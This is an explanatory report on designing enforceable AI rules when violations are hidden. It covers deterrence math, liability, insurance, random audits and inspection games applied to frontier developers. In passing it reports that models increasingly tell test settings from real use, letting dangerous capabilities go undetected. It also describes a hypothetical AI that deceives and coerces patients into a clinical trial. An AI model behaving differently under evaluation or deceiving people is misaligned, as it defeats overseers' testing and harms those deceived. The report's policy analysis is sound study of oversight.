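# Designing AI rules whose enforcement does not depend on detecting violations

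## Why hidden violations defeat ordinary enforcement

Weak observability means that a regulator seldom learns whether a company followed a rule, or learns it only from the company. Tax authorities and pollution inspectors have long worked under this condition. It is also normal for rules on artificial intelligence (AI), many of which govern events inside a laboratory, such as how staff tested a model, who used it before its release, and what managers did when a test went badly. Lawmakers have five main ways to give such rules some force. They can require companies to publish information, make them pay for harm, prescribe procedures, inspect at random, or give companies and their employees a reason to come forward. All five still rely on observing something, but it is easier to see than the violation. Each fails when companies can hide or fake that substitute, or when nobody acts on it.

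### The deterrence condition

Suppose a law requires a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. A proper test would delay the release and cost the company 10 million dollars in staff time and lost sales. The company skips the test and releases the model on schedule. The model works well, and nobody outside the company has any reason to ask about the test.

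Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an article from 1968, gave economists their standard way of analysing this choice. Becker treated breaking a rule as an ordinary decision under uncertainty. An offender who gains Y faces a probability p of conviction and a punishment worth f in money, so the expected utility of the offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U is the utility of a given income. For a company that cares only about average profit, utility is simply money and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. With G for the gain and F for the penalty, a rule deters such a company only if

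p × F > G.

Suppose a company saves 10 million dollars through an omission, and regulators find and punish 2 percent of such omissions. If the fine is 1 million dollars, the penalty cap in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 dollars, one five-hundredth of the gain. To deter the company at the same rate of detection, the fine would have to exceed 10,000,000 / 0.02 = 500 million dollars. Better detection alone would not be enough, because with a fine of 1 million dollars, even a company certain of punishment would still gain 9 million dollars.

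*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same condition to Indian data protection, where the balance is different. In its illustrative figures, a company saves 10 crore rupees (100 million) a year by not complying, and risks a fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore. Penalties on that scale deter once the joint probability of a breach and a sanction passes about 3 percent, so the regulator's capacity to detect matters more than the size of the fine. In the AI example, adding a 499 million dollar loss of goodwill to the fine would make the developer indifferent between complying and violating. But the company loses that goodwill only if somebody finds out, so the expected reputational penalty shrinks with p just as the expected fine does.

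The obvious remedy for rare detection is a much larger fine. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the textbook formula, which sets the fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If 2 percent of violations are detected, the fine should be fifty times the harm. Becker's analysis even favoured low detection in some conditions, because inspectors cost money and fines cost society almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a state can let the probability of detection fall towards zero and raise the fine to match.

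In practice, fines can only be raised so far. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a small developer facing a 500 million dollar fine would be judgment-proof, meaning it would have too few assets to pay and therefore too little reason to take care. The largest developers could pay, but their fines would still need to be proportionate to the violation. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well take 5,000. By the same logic, a developer that already faces ruin for a skipped test has little to lose by concealing something worse. Very heavy penalties also seem unfair to people, and Becker suggested that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict, which lowers p again.

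Mistaken findings weaken large fines further. Polinsky and Shavell consider a regulator whose investigations wrongly clear a violator with probability a and wrongly punish a compliant company with probability c. Breaking the rule then raises the expected penalty by only (1 − a − c)pF, because a compliant company also risks the fine. If each error has a one in ten chance, the fine in the example has to rise from 500 million to 625 million dollars, and a company that ran every test has a 1 in 500 chance of paying it.

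A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows p, because to calculate it a regulator would have to count the violations it missed. If p were 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, the fine would have to be $5 billion.

### Why AI conduct is hard to observe

In Becker's model the state sets p through its spending on police and courts, but in AI the regulated company partly determines it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that chooses how open its product will be to inspection, at or above a minimum required by customers or regulators. Extra openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely, so the vendor chooses the minimum. The result may be proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but spends less on reducing the underlying harm than society would want.

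Much of the relevant conduct happens before any customer uses a model. Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and help build successors. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a public release produces user reports, press coverage and scrutiny by researchers whether or not the company cooperates, while internal use does not. They also point out that regulators often cannot demand the facts that would show a law applies to a system, such as its abilities and the computing power behind it, until they have shown that the law applies. American nuclear regulators, by comparison, keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

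Outsiders have only fragmentary information about internal models, and no standard procedure exists for reporting on them. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that in many cases laboratories had not put internal safeguards in place. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. The public learned of the employees' fears because people chose to talk. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, November 2026), a forum post, uses a chart from the evaluation group METR to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by about five points on a capability index, averaged from late February to late September 2026. That estimate depends on when most employees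 could first use each model, which no outsider could have observed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that would help outsiders judge the risk, including how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Even when a model's existence is public, the company usually holds the evidence about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on non-public information. They can also refuse such an assessment. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and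 Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, but they often do not. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a trap in which a claimant must justify a request for evidence with facts that only the company has. They surveyed 24 proceedings over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for criminal trials. Courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. Forensic software differs from a frontier model, but the history of FST, a program similar to TrueAllele, suggests that flaws can stay hidden when courts refuse disclosure. After a court ordered the release of FST's code, an audit found an undocumented design choice that later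 proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

Even a regulator with access to a model can miss violations, because tests are noisy. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, point out that a model may fail on one sample of test data and pass on another, while the regulator must prove non-compliance. They also prove that, under some requirements, a provider with two failing models can pass by switching between them at random, without improving either. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that of the 24 tasks an agent passed at least once in repeated trials, it passed only 12 every time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three tries, which a benchmark would probably treat as satisfactory. But a prompt that draws a harmful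 answer one time in ten will show no failure in three tries 73 percent of the time.

Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A regulator that reruns a company's test and gets a worse result has therefore not yet shown that the company lied about its result, because the model may have behaved differently in the two runs.

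Finally, a skipped test may do no harm for years, or ever. If the untested model is safe, no accident will draw attention to the omission. If the model does cause harm, the developer may have updated or withdrawn it by then, and Cen and colleagues note that nobody can then examine the version responsible. Repeated violations, which expose many ordinary offenders, are less likely to expose a developer. Stigler gives the chance of at least one detection in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of detecting each offence. If p is 2 percent, a motorist who speeds 200 times has a 98 percent chance of getting caught at least once, while a developer that skips the test on four models has a chance of about 8 percent.

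### Five designs and what each must observe

Liability for harm makes a company pay those it injures. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless, so a court need only examine the harm and its link to the company, not the company's conduct. Under negligence, the company pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, so the hidden conduct must be examined. As Polinsky and Shavell explain, somebody must decide what proper care was and find out whether the defendant took it.

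A disclosure mandate requires a developer to publish specified information or give it to a regulator. The information might include the results of the cyberattack test or a safety framework, which explains how the developer assesses and limits severe risks. A developer that skipped the test must then either leave a visible gap or write something false.

A required procedure is a duty to plan, test, document or manage risk in a set way, whatever the outcome. The cyberattack test is one such procedure, and the example shows that a duty to test accomplishes little on its own. Required procedures are easier to enforce when they leave records that an inspector can check afterwards, such as dated logs or a named officer's signature.

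Random audits select their targets by chance, so no company can predict an inspection. Of the five designs, this one comes closest to detecting violations directly, because inspectors examine the conduct itself, though only in a few cases.

A self-reporting incentive makes a company better off reporting its own breach or incident than hiding it. It is often a safe harbour, which protects companies from some or all penalties if they meet stated conditions, such as prompt reporting. Rewards and legal protection can also encourage employees to report violations. Several people usually know when a company has skipped a test, and any of them could tell the regulator.

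| Design | What someone must still see | How the substitute fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | The harm, and its link to the company | Harm comes late, or nobody can trace it to the model |
| Disclosure mandate | A document | The company writes it vaguely or falsely, or nobody reads it |
| Required procedure | A procedure, or the records it leaves | Staff go through the motions |
| Random audit | A small sample of conduct | The company controls what inspectors can examine |
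| Self-reporting incentive | A message from the company or an insider | Silence costs the company or the insider less |

Penalizing something easier to detect can create other problems. Polinsky and Shavell compare penalties for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, with penalties for the spill that may follow. A spill may be easier to notice than a bad tank, but most bad tanks never leak, so the penalty for a spill has to be much larger to deter equally well. That penalty may be more than the company can pay. A regulator can check in minutes whether a company has published a document, but the company can produce one without making anything safer.

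### What different kinds of evidence can show

A formal model's conclusions depend on companies responding to incentives as the model assumes. Under Becker's condition, an expected penalty of 20,000 dollars cannot outweigh a gain of 10 million for a company interested only in profit. This does not mean that developers skip tests, since managers may comply out of conviction or because they overestimate the chance of getting caught. Burnat and Davidson state that their model yields hypotheses, not effect sizes. In their worked example, independent audits and easier switching between vendors together cut the probability of harm from 0.37 to zero, but the inputs are illustrative and do not describe an actual market.

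Researchers can measure a rule's effect by applying it to randomly chosen people or firms and comparing them with the rest. But the results may not carry over to AI companies. Students playing for small stakes in a laboratory, or factories whose chimney emissions an inspector can measure, face choices unlike those of a company deciding whether to delay a model.

Records of inspections, fines and incidents cover real companies, often over many years, but they contain only what somebody saw. If recorded violations fall after a new law, companies may be breaking the rule less or hiding it better, and you can't tell which from the count alone. A rise in reported incidents could likewise mean more incidents or better reporting. Records for AI are also thin. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well risk management works in practice, partly because incident reporting and monitoring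 were lacking.

Individual cases can show how a design worked or failed, including who knew what and when they spoke. They are poor evidence of how often either happens, because they leave out the breaches that companies concealed successfully. A hidden breach becomes a case only when an insider talks, an inspector gets lucky or something goes wrong.

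## Models of liability and insurance

Courts impose liability after harm has occurred, so nobody has to inspect the laboratory beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability works better than regulating safety directly: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. AI developers usually know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability, but they might be unable to pay for the harm, or nobody might sue.

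### Strict liability and negligence

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2 percent chance of causing 10 billion dollars of harm. A precaution costing 50 million dollars, such as a longer round of testing and repairs, would cut the chance to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from 200 million dollars to 100 million, so the precaution would save society more than it costs. Under strict liability the developer pays for the harm, so its expected bill is 200 million dollars without the precaution and 150 million with it, including the cost of the precaution. A company that cares only about average profit would therefore take the precaution, even though nobody checks whether it did.

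Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the general proof. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The best level of care for society is the x that minimises

x + p(x)h.

A company under strict liability pays x for care and h whenever it causes an accident, so it minimises the same expression and chooses the same x. At that point, one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. The court needs to establish the harm and its cause, but not x. The result therefore also holds for care that no court could reconstruct, such as how often a driver checks the mirror (Shavell's example) or, at an AI company, perhaps how long an engineer spends on a strange test result.

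Under negligence, the developer in the example still takes the precaution if the court sets the right standard and can see what the developer did, because the precaution costs 50 million dollars, less than the expected liability of 200 million from skipping it. But if the court would discover a skipped precaution in fewer than one case in four, the expected liability drops below 50 million and skipping is cheaper.

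A negligence rule also leaves some of the cost with the victims. Even after the developer takes the precaution, the release carries 100 million dollars of expected harm, and a careful developer pays none of it. If the model were worth 120 million dollars to the developer, it would release the model even though the precaution and the remaining risk together cost 150 million. Under strict liability, the developer would bear both costs and would not release it.

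The case for negligence rests partly on cost. Shavell (2012) points out that regulators check conduct whether or not anyone gets hurt, while courts examine it only after harm. In the example, courts would examine only one or two releases in a hundred, so they could look at each much more closely than an inspector could. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, accepts that strict liability might reduce risk where negligence is hard to prove, but argues that potential victims still lose if their insurance costs rise by more than the added safety is worth.

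### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell's proof requires a company that can pay for all the harm. If the developer has only 2 billion dollars in assets, it can lose no more than that, however large the judgment. Cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent then saves it 1 percent of 2 billion, or 20 million dollars. The precaution would still save society 100 million, but it costs the developer 50 million, so the developer skips it. The developer would need about 5 billion dollars in assets before strict liability made the precaution worth its cost.

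Some AI harms could cost more than any company's total assets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use an AI system to deploy a more destructive virus.

Negligence is somewhat less vulnerable to this judgment-proof problem, provided the court can see whether the company took care. A company that meets the standard owes nothing, so taking the precaution saves it the whole expected judgment, which is 2 percent of its assets instead of 1 percent. In the example, assets of 2.5 billion dollars would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile. If the court would discover only half of all omissions, the company would again need 5 billion.

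Shavell's survey considers several remedies. A state can require a minimum level of assets, but a floor of 5 billion dollars would shut out small developers, including some whose products are worth more than the harm they risk. It can also make a richer party with some control over the company, such as its parent, liable for the harm. Or it can charge the company in advance for the expected harm. A developer with 2 billion dollars can afford a charge of 200 million without the precaution or 100 million with it, and the 100 million saved again justifies spending 50 million on the precaution. But whoever sets the charge must know the probability of an accident before one happens, and so must know what precautions the company has taken.

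The proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay in full, modeled on the associations that cover the debts of failed American insurers. In the example, the developer's rivals would owe the remaining $8 billion. The precaution would reduce their expected liability by $80 million, so they would save money even if they paid for it themselves. This gives developers a strong reason to monitor each other, but to do so they would have to find out what was happening inside a competitor's laboratory.

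### Harm that nobody can trace

A company that can pay may still avoid liability because nobody sues. Shavell describes an accident that costs its victim 100 dollars and would cost 200 dollars to sue over. The injurer could prevent almost all such accidents by spending 1 dollar on each, but has no reason to, because no victim will sue. Liability can also fail because a harm has too many causes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be the main instrument of AI policy, concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that election interference is unlikely to lead to a claim. The same essay says that a developer could not reasonably be held liable for the consequences of speeding up the race by publishing technical details that help its rivals catch up.

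If victims obtain payment for only one harm in four, the precaution in the example saves even a very rich developer only 25 million dollars, so the developer skips the precaution. The remedy for rarely detected violations, dividing the fine by the probability of detection, also works for damages. If courts collect for one harm in four, they should award four times the harm, here 40 billion dollars, which restores the full saving of 100 million. Shavell would reserve such multiples for injurers who are likely to escape liability, such as a firm that dumps toxic waste at night.

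However, multiplied damages make the judgment-proof problem worse. A developer that cannot pay 10 billion dollars will not take more care because it would owe 40 billion. If it has to pay for only one harm in four, it would need 20 billion dollars in assets before the precaution was worth its cost. The court must also estimate how many harms never lead to a lawsuit, which is as hard as estimating how many violations a regulator misses.

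Sometimes a court knows that a model could have caused the harm but not whether it did. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the harm exceeds 50 percent. Suppose there is also a 3 percent chance that hackers using other tools will cause the same 10 billion dollars of damage. After an attack, the probability that the developer's model was responsible is 40 percent if the developer skipped the precaution and 25 percent if it took it. Both are below 50 percent, so the developer never pays and has no reason to take care.

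Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. Under this rule, a developer that skipped the precaution would pay 40 percent of the damage in the 5 percent of cases where an attack occurs, while one that took it would pay 25 percent in 4 percent of cases. The expected payments would be $200 million and $100 million, the same as if the cause were always known. But a court can calculate these shares only if it knows how the precaution affects the risk and whether the developer took it. If the court charged a flat 25 percent after every attack, the precaution would save the developer only $25 million.

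Another option is to shift the burden of proof, so that the developer pays unless it can show that its model did not cause the harm. If it can never show this, it pays for every attack, and its expected liability is 500 million dollars without the precaution and 400 million with it. The precaution saves the developer 100 million, so it takes care. However, it also pays for 300 million dollars of harm that other people caused, and it may abandon a product that was worth releasing. A developer with reliable logs could avoid much of that cost, so shifting the burden gives companies a reason to keep evidence that they might prefer not to have under the ordinary rule.

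### Combining liability with regulation

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) turns these weaknesses into a formal comparison. Companies differ in how much harm they could cause. Each knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are spread across the industry, so it sets one standard, suited to the average company. Safer companies then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each company adjusts its care to its own risk, but it minimises

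x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance of a lawsuit after harm and y is the company's assets. It takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or y is below h.

If companies can always pay and are always sued, liability alone is best. If q or y is very low, no policy does better than regulation alone, because liability no longer affects what companies do. In between, the two work best together. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

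This model seems to favor regulation for a technology that could cause enormous harm in untraceable ways. But Shavell assumes that every company meets the regulatory standard because it must do so to operate. That assumption is reasonable for a rule about chimney height, which is easy to check. A developer that can skip a required test unnoticed weakens regulation much as one that can escape suit weakens liability, and the regulator, unlike a court, has no visible accident to start from.

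Legal scholars disagree about how to balance liability and regulation for AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal addresses harms too large for any court to collect damages for afterwards. Weil would have courts charge for the risk of such a harm when a smaller accident shows that the risk existed.

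Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into taking part. Several fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but the case also shows that the developer released a system it wrongly believed to be safe. If training and releasing that system carried a one in a million chance of human extinction, Weil would add punitive damages equal to a millionth of the loss extinction would cause. For 8 billion lives valued at 10 million dollars each, those damages would be 80 billion dollars.

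Each injured person's share of the punitive damages is

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ).

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, 80 billion dollars in this case. Cₚ is the harm to this plaintiff, and Cₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the system. Eₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of such an injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. Eₐ is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms. A patient who suffered a tenth of the total compensable harm would receive 8 billion dollars if Eₚ equaled Eₐ, and 4 billion if Eₚ were half of Eₐ.

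The formula is meant to stop developers from preventing only small, embarrassing accidents while ignoring the large risk. A developer that does this pays less in ordinary damages, but its punitive damages stay the same unless it prevents the small accidents altogether. The judgment-proof problem quickly returns, however, because few companies could pay 80 billion dollars for a failed clinical trial.

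In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) raises four objections to such awards. They would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlation in an ad hoc way, with widely varying results. The signal to developers would be so indirect that they might consider good lawyers a less risky investment than safety measures.

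Weil's article partly anticipates the worry about estimates. It proposes that evaluators measure whether a system could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to try, then add up the expected harm. A jury would ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated when training or releasing the system, given what the actual developer knew or should have known. This is more disciplined than guessing, but it relies on tests that models can recognise and on information held by the company.

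Weil's *The limits of liability*, published in August 2024, does not respond to Trout, but it concedes a point close to the second objection: the scheme gives developers too little reason to prevent a catastrophe if smaller incidents are unlikely to precede it. Even when smaller incidents do occur, a developer facing billions in punitive damages for one injured patient would have good reason to settle quietly. Weil still supported the proposal in a February 2026 talk listed by Harvard College (2026), which combined it with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

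### When insurance reduces harm

Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem by making sure that there is money to pay victims. It also turns a large, uncertain future loss into a premium due now, which matters if managers discount distant disasters or expect to have left by then. A developer with 2 billion dollars in assets would not buy full cover voluntarily, since most of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims. Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that owes its victims nothing has no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised a draft report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause.

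Whether compulsory insurance makes the developer more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. The table continues the same example, in millions of dollars. It excludes the $50 million cost of the precaution and any profit for the insurer.

| Developer with 2 billion dollars in assets | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 40 | 20 | 20 |
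| Full cover, insurer sees the precaution | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Full cover, insurer does not see it | 200 | 200 | 0 |

If the insurer can see the precaution, it halves the premium, and the developer spends the 50 million. If the insurer cannot see it, it assumes the developer has not taken the precaution and charges 200 million regardless. The developer then has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance, an effect economists call moral hazard. Making the developer pay the first part of any loss would help a little, but the developer has only 2 billion dollars to lose, so its saving from taking the precaution could not exceed the original 20 million. Shavell notes that when insurers cannot observe care, a state may do better to forbid liability insurance than to require it.

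*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers made their customers safer and cases in which they did not. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but states that the company did not fund the research. In Trout's framework, insurance has more room to help where companies already take too little care because they cannot pay damages, expect a government rescue, or underestimate rare disasters. Insurers must then do enough monitoring and pricing to outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates.

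Trout sees plenty of room for improvement at frontier developers because they are racing for market share, safety research benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and young companies with optimistic founders tend to underrate disaster. Trout does not expect the market to produce the right insurer by itself, so the article recommends requiring a few major developers to insure, but only against the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would provide the cover. Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer they own themselves, because that would leave the risk with the same company and give no outsider a reason to inspect it.

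### The nuclear model

The closest precedent is nuclear power. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes copying three features of the nuclear industry's liability system for events that cause, or easily could have caused, an AI catastrophe. Liability would be strict, so nobody would have to prove carelessness. Only the developer would be liable, which reduces litigation and spares insurers from covering the same accident through several companies. Liability would also be capped, because premiums for unlimited liability would be prohibitively expensive.

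A legal cap on liability need not make a company more careless, because its assets already limit what it can pay. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay and require insurance up to that amount. In the running example, any cap above 5 billion dollars would make the precaution worthwhile, as long as the premium reflected it. Trout argues that raising a cap far beyond 200 billion would probably reduce how much developers do without making them more careful. Exclusivity also has a drawback, since the businesses that use a model lose a reason to take care. Trout thinks this matters less as models become more autonomous and users control less of what the models do.

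Nuclear insurers inspect the plants they cover. They pool their money in American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on nuclear liability cover. It sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares its recommendations with operators. A separate mutual requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute reported them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Government inspectors with live access to plant data were also at work throughout, so the nuclear record cannot show how much insurers would achieve alone. Nuclear insurers also had physical plants to examine and engineers who knew what to look for.

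Trout's other 2024 paper criticises how the American government charged nuclear operators for its own backup cover. The charge was a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed rate, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. For uninsurable AI risks, Trout would have the government charge a fee for each large training run, based on regular surveys of experts, including the developers themselves. The survey would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted, a method that rewards honesty if most others are honest. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, so that it cannot use them to lower the fee. But the fee would rise with computing power, so unless the experts could also tell careful developers from careless ones, it would have the same fault as the nuclear charge.

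### The warning from cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is a less encouraging precedent, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew on cybersecurity in a 2025 paper about the limits of using liability and insurance to regulate AI safety. Trout's 2025 article acknowledges that critics of regulation by insurance have documented failures across several industries. Insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Hiding information is an especially awkward problem for rules meant to cope with hidden conduct, because an insurer that pays when its customer loses a lawsuit can save money either by preventing the accident or by making sure nobody can prove what caused it.

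A more basic weakness of current AI cover is that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in older policies that don't mention AI, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found. The report's many contributors include Weil and several insurance executives. Cyber insurance had the same ambiguity. A premium that doesn't account for AI use cannot fall when a company uses AI more carefully, as in the last row of the table. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported mature controls over autonomous agents.

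Better data may not solve this quickly. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so past losses are a poor guide to next year's. More than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test systems directly instead of waiting for loss records, and they think cover worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For the worst risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, they expect that special institutions will be needed, possibly including a developers' mutual and government backing. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from their policies, which removes the moral hazard but also any reason for the insurer to inspect.

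## Models of random audits and self-reporting

Economists model random audits as a game because a company's best choice depends on how often the agency inspects, and the agency's best choice depends on how often companies cheat.

### The inspection game

Suppose a company can gain 10 by skipping a required test. An inspection always reveals the breach, and the company then keeps its gain but pays a fine of 100. An inspection costs the agency 1, and catching a breach is worth 5 to it. The table gives the company's payoff first and the agency's second.

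| | Agency inspects | Agency does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company skips the test | −90, 4 | 10, 0 |
| Company runs the test | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the agency always inspected, every company would run the test and the inspections would be wasted. If it never inspected, every company would skip the test, and inspecting would pay again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. The company is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain, so the agency's inspection rate p satisfies

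p × 100 = 10, or p = 10 percent.

The agency is indifferent when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of looking, so the companies' cheating rate q satisfies

q × 5 = 1, or q = 20 percent.

The fine appears only in the first equation. If lawmakers double it to 200, the agency inspects 5 percent of the time instead of 10, and companies still cheat 20 percent of the time. Cheating falls only if the agency's payoffs change. Halving the cost of an inspection, or doubling the value of catching a violation, would cut cheating to 10 percent.

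The political scientist George Tsebelis published this result in 1989, and it contradicts the usual reading of Becker. As Spengler explains, higher fines reduce crime in Becker's analysis because it takes the chance of detection as given, whereas Tsebelis made that chance depend on what the inspector stands to gain. In a doctoral thesis on corruption, Spengler (2014) added players to model a client and an official who might collude, and found that higher penalties on the client made corruption more likely.

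Tsebelis's result has limits. If the agency kept part of each fine, so that doubling the fine also raised the value to the agency of catching a violator from 5 to 10, cheating would fall by half. And if the fine is smaller than the gain from cheating, as when a developer saves $10 million and risks a $1 million fine, companies cheat no matter how often the agency inspects.

The same game can arise within AI training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve programming problems and another to decide when to challenge its answers. With the payoffs above, their formulas give the same rates of 10 and 20 percent. The formulas also include a penalty for challenging a good answer. If the agency lost an extra 1 whenever it inspected a compliant company, perhaps through complaints, companies would cheat 33 percent of the time instead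 of 20. The researchers found that fixed rewards did not reliably keep the two models at a good outcome, so they adjusted the rewards during training. This cut false or unfounded answers on programming benchmarks by up to 52 percent.

### Committing to an inspection rate

The agency can do much better if it moves first. Suppose each catch is worth 5 because it prevents that much harm to the public. In the equilibrium where the agency doesn't move first, it inspects 10 of every 100 companies, at a cost of 10. Twenty companies cheat and it catches two, so the other 18 cause harm of 90, which brings inspection costs and harm to 100. Doubling the fine doesn't change this total, because the agency spends 5 less on inspections but the public suffers 5 more in harm.

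Now suppose the agency announces that it will inspect 11 percent of companies, chosen at random, and keeps its word. The expected penalty is 11 and the gain is 10, so every company runs the test. The total cost falls from 100 to 11. Higher fines also become useful again, because with a fine of 200 the agency needs to inspect only slightly more than 5 percent.

An inspector gains by announcing a strategy and being bound by it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call leadership in *Inspection games*. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) had earlier argued in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under reasonable assumptions, announced procedures lead to lawful behaviour even when inspections can produce false alarms.

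Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, apply the idea to requests that a company delete someone's data. Removing the data's influence from a trained model makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly, and an auditor can test the result only statistically. They prove that an auditor does better by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret, and in their simulations the audited company did better too. They also found that the auditor can sometimes inspect less as deletion requests increase, because the company then deletes less thoroughly and its failures are easier to detect.

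The promise is hard to keep because, once every company complies, the agency pays 1 for each inspection and finds no violations. An agency that is short of money, or whose managers are judged by the violations they find, will be tempted to stop inspecting. If companies expect that, the announcement has no effect and cheating returns to 20 percent.

The promise is harder to check in a small industry. If an agency gives each of five frontier developers an independent 11 percent chance of inspection every year, there is a 56 percent chance that it will inspect none of them in a given year and a 31 percent chance that it will inspect none in two years. Observers could therefore learn little from a year without inspections about whether the agency was keeping its promise. A public lottery that obliged the agency to inspect whichever companies were drawn would be easier to verify.

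An agency might also keep inspecting because it wants the information. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models companies that can cheat only while a loophole is open, which the agency cannot directly see. Catching a violation proves that the loophole is open, and a run of clean inspections suggests that it has closed, though it may reopen. A short-sighted agency stops inspecting when the loophole seems closed and fails to notice when it reopens. In the long run, such an agency does no better than one that ignores its data.

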